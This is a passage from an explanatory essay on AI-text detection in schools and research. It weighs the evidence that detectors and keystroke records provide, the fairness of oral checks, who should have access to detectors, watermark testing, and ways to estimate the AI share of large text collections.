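The calculation multiplies the odds after the flag by a likelihood ratio for the conversation. This is valid only if honest students who trigger the detector are no worse at explaining their work than other honest students. A student who speaks English as a second language and writes it formulaically might both trigger the detector and struggle in the conversation, so 76% would be too high for that student.

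### Why a second detector may add little

Detectors that treat predictable wording as a sign of AI tend to make the same mistakes. In the 2023 TOEFL experiment, for example, all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 essays. Bassett and colleagues compare agreement between detectors to a consensus among phrenologists, who claimed to read character from the shape of the skull.

The comparison doesn't fit every pair of detectors. Visokay and colleagues ran the free Pangram model, a trained classifier, and Binoculars, which measures predictability, on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. Both detectors flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the roughly 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. When detectors work this differently, agreement between them can be real evidence, although this may not hold for student essays.

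Two detectors from the same company were much less independent. On a benchmark of AI text, Pangram 4 missed 36% of the texts that the free Pangram model had missed, but only 4% of those the free model had caught. This suggests that the two models rely on similar features, although these errors are missed AI texts rather than false flags.

Requiring detectors to agree also means they catch fewer AI images. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) reports that, in a test on 400 images, requiring two detectors to agree instead of relying on one cut the false positive rate from 28% to 2%. Requiring agreement between the two least similar detectors eliminated false positives but caught only 15 of the 200 AI images.

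### Drafts, keystrokes and conversations

Records of how someone wrote a text are more independent of a detector because they don't depend on the style of the finished prose. Hao explains that people pause, type in bursts, and go back to revise. Pasting in an essay leaves few of these traces, and copying one out by hand distorts them. Hao recommends adding keystroke logs or video of the writing session to a detector's result where possible.

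Goldbach, whose company sells writing-process software, calls a draft history "the one thing a paraphrasing tool cannot fake". Bassett and colleagues reply that AI agents can now write and revise a document over time, leaving a history that may look just like a person's. A draft history therefore doesn't prove that a student wrote the work, but it still has some value because many students who use AI won't go to the trouble of faking one.

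Programming courses offer some evidence of how students feel about such records. Tran, Brown and Price (2026), in *I never knew what Provena did*, surveyed students in an introductory Python course that required them to install Provena, which records their keystrokes as they write code. Of the 158 students, 73 gave usable answers.

Most students didn't mind the recording. If the tool had no bugs, 70% would be happy to keep using it, and some valued it as proof of their own work. But half worried that it would mistake their normal habits for cheating, 22% felt pressure from being recorded, and 14% said it made them less willing to experiment or make mistakes. One student feared that getting the code right on the first try would look suspicious.

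These results may be too favorable. Fewer than half the class took part, Price designed the tool, and the instructors didn't use it to accuse anyone that semester. Students would probably worry more if a recording could lead to a hearing.

Process records can be unfair to people who work outside the recorded program. A tenth of each homework grade on the Python course depended on Provena collecting a log, and a student who edited code in another program could be marked for follow-up. Someone who drafts essays on paper or on an offline computer would have the same problem. Tran and colleagues also describe an earlier keystroke tool whose plagiarism check flagged nearly every file because students had to paste in starter code. Bassett and colleagues say that universities that want drafts must tell students in writing before they start, and that a missing draft is not evidence of guilt.

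Investigations take up staff time too. In earlier semesters, the Python instructors filed many misconduct reports over AI use, which took a disproportionate amount of their time. They switched to deducting marks for programming techniques the course hadn't taught. This is quicker, but it can penalize a student who learned the technique in another class.

Teachers can talk to students about their work without any software. At ten minutes each, speaking to the 104 flagged students in the earlier example would take about 17 hours, and speaking to all 2,000 would take 333. Speaking only to flagged students saves time but makes the conversation feel like an interrogation. Bassett and colleagues would let teachers ask students to discuss their work as part of the assessment, and a student who refused would fail it. They accept that refusing or being unable to discuss the work could also be strong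 evidence in a misconduct investigation. But they argue that once a student is under investigation, silence shouldn't count against the student.

In *Stop investigating, start teaching*, Mandernach (2026) proposes that instructors stop trying to prove AI misuse and instead find out what students understand. This suits a course whose purpose is to teach the subject, but it doesn't show who wrote an essay, because a student can understand one that AI wrote. Goldbach objects that oral exams, one way to check understanding, favor people who think quickly and speak comfortably over those who think slowly and write well.

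Hao suggests combining take-home essays with supervised writing and checking whether each student's work is consistent. But Bassett and colleagues warn that a suspicious teacher will notice differences and overlook ordinary improvement. Setting the supervised task for everyone in advance would at least avoid singling anyone out.

### Who should be able to run the test?

In October 2026, a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of the story that had just won the Caine Prize for African Writing. Visokay and colleagues write that the organizers put the award under review and that the author denies using AI. If detectors were limited to trained users, fewer people could make accusations like this. But a journalist might well qualify as a trained user, and many of the teachers who misused Turnitin's scores had access through their jobs.

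Restricting access also makes a detector harder to evade. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) describes this trade-off between access and evasion for AI-generated images, audio and video. A developer can publish the whole model, let anyone submit files, or keep the detector for a few important cases. The experts consulted for the paper found no best choice, and wanted journalists and civil society groups to have more access.

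The trade-off also applies to text watermarks. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a public detector adds a real but limited risk, and that a developer could compromise by publishing one of two keys.

The strongest argument against restricting access is that outsiders can't check the results. Nemecek and colleagues couldn't test the watermark detectors that companies use, so they tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two small open models. At a 1% false positive rate, it detected 39% of 200-token prose passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token ones. OpenAI reported about 80% and 95% for its own watermark at those lengths. Nobody outside the company can find out whether its method is better or its test was easier.

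An accused person has the same difficulty, as Nemecek and colleagues point out. If a company's detector wrongly attributes someone's writing to the company's model, that person can challenge the result only through the company's tools. They propose giving accredited outsiders access to the scores and creating a way to dispute results that doesn't depend on the vendor alone. A university could then have an independent examiner rerun the test for an accused student without public access to the detector. This would expose a faulty test or a misread result, but if the student's style caused the error, rerunning the same detector would usually repeat it.

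### Not releasing the tool

Bassett and colleagues recommend that schools stop using detectors. Hao replies that society responds to car accidents by making cars safer and regulating them, rather than banning them. The analogy supports a regulated release better than it supports the present situation, since drivers need licenses and cars have to meet safety standards before sale.

The main objection to withholding a detector is that people will use another one, as schools could when OpenAI withdrew its classifier. Withholding a detector therefore prevents harm only if its users don't switch to something worse. It is easiest to justify when the detector is weak and better ones are available.

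### Estimates for whole collections

A detector can be useful without judging anyone if the question is how much AI text a large collection contains. The share of texts it flags includes false positives and leaves out missed AI texts, but a researcher who knows both error rates can correct for them:

AI share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

The classifier that OpenAI withdrew flagged 124 of the 1,000 essays in the first section's example, and most of those flags were wrong. The formula still gives the correct share of AI-written essays, (12.4 − 9) ÷ (26 − 9) = 20%. With 1,000 essays, chance could easily move that estimate by 12 percentage points either way, but with 100,000 it would move it by only about one point.

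The correction fails if the classifier's error rates on the collection differ from the ones the researcher assumed. If its false positive rate on these essays were 11% and the researcher assumed 9%, they would estimate from the same 124 flags that AI wrote 20% of the essays, when the true figure was about 9%. This is why Visokay and colleagues measured false positives on old pages from the same web archive they were studying. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and estimated that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text by August 2026. They couldn't use the archive to measure how much AI text their detectors missed, so they estimated that from other collections.

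Researchers can also estimate how much of a collection of text is AI-written without judging individual documents. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) does this for peer reviews. The researchers had a language model write reviews from the instructions given to human reviewers, compared word frequencies in the human and AI reviews, and calculated which mixture of the two best matched a conference's real reviews.

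Group estimates can still be unfair to a group. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) applied a method of this kind to research papers from before large language models were in use. The method attributed 13.1% of review papers and 1.9% of other papers to AI, when the true figures were close to zero. The researchers corrected for this bias in their later estimates. Without the correction, people who write review papers would have seemed far more likely than their colleagues to use AI.
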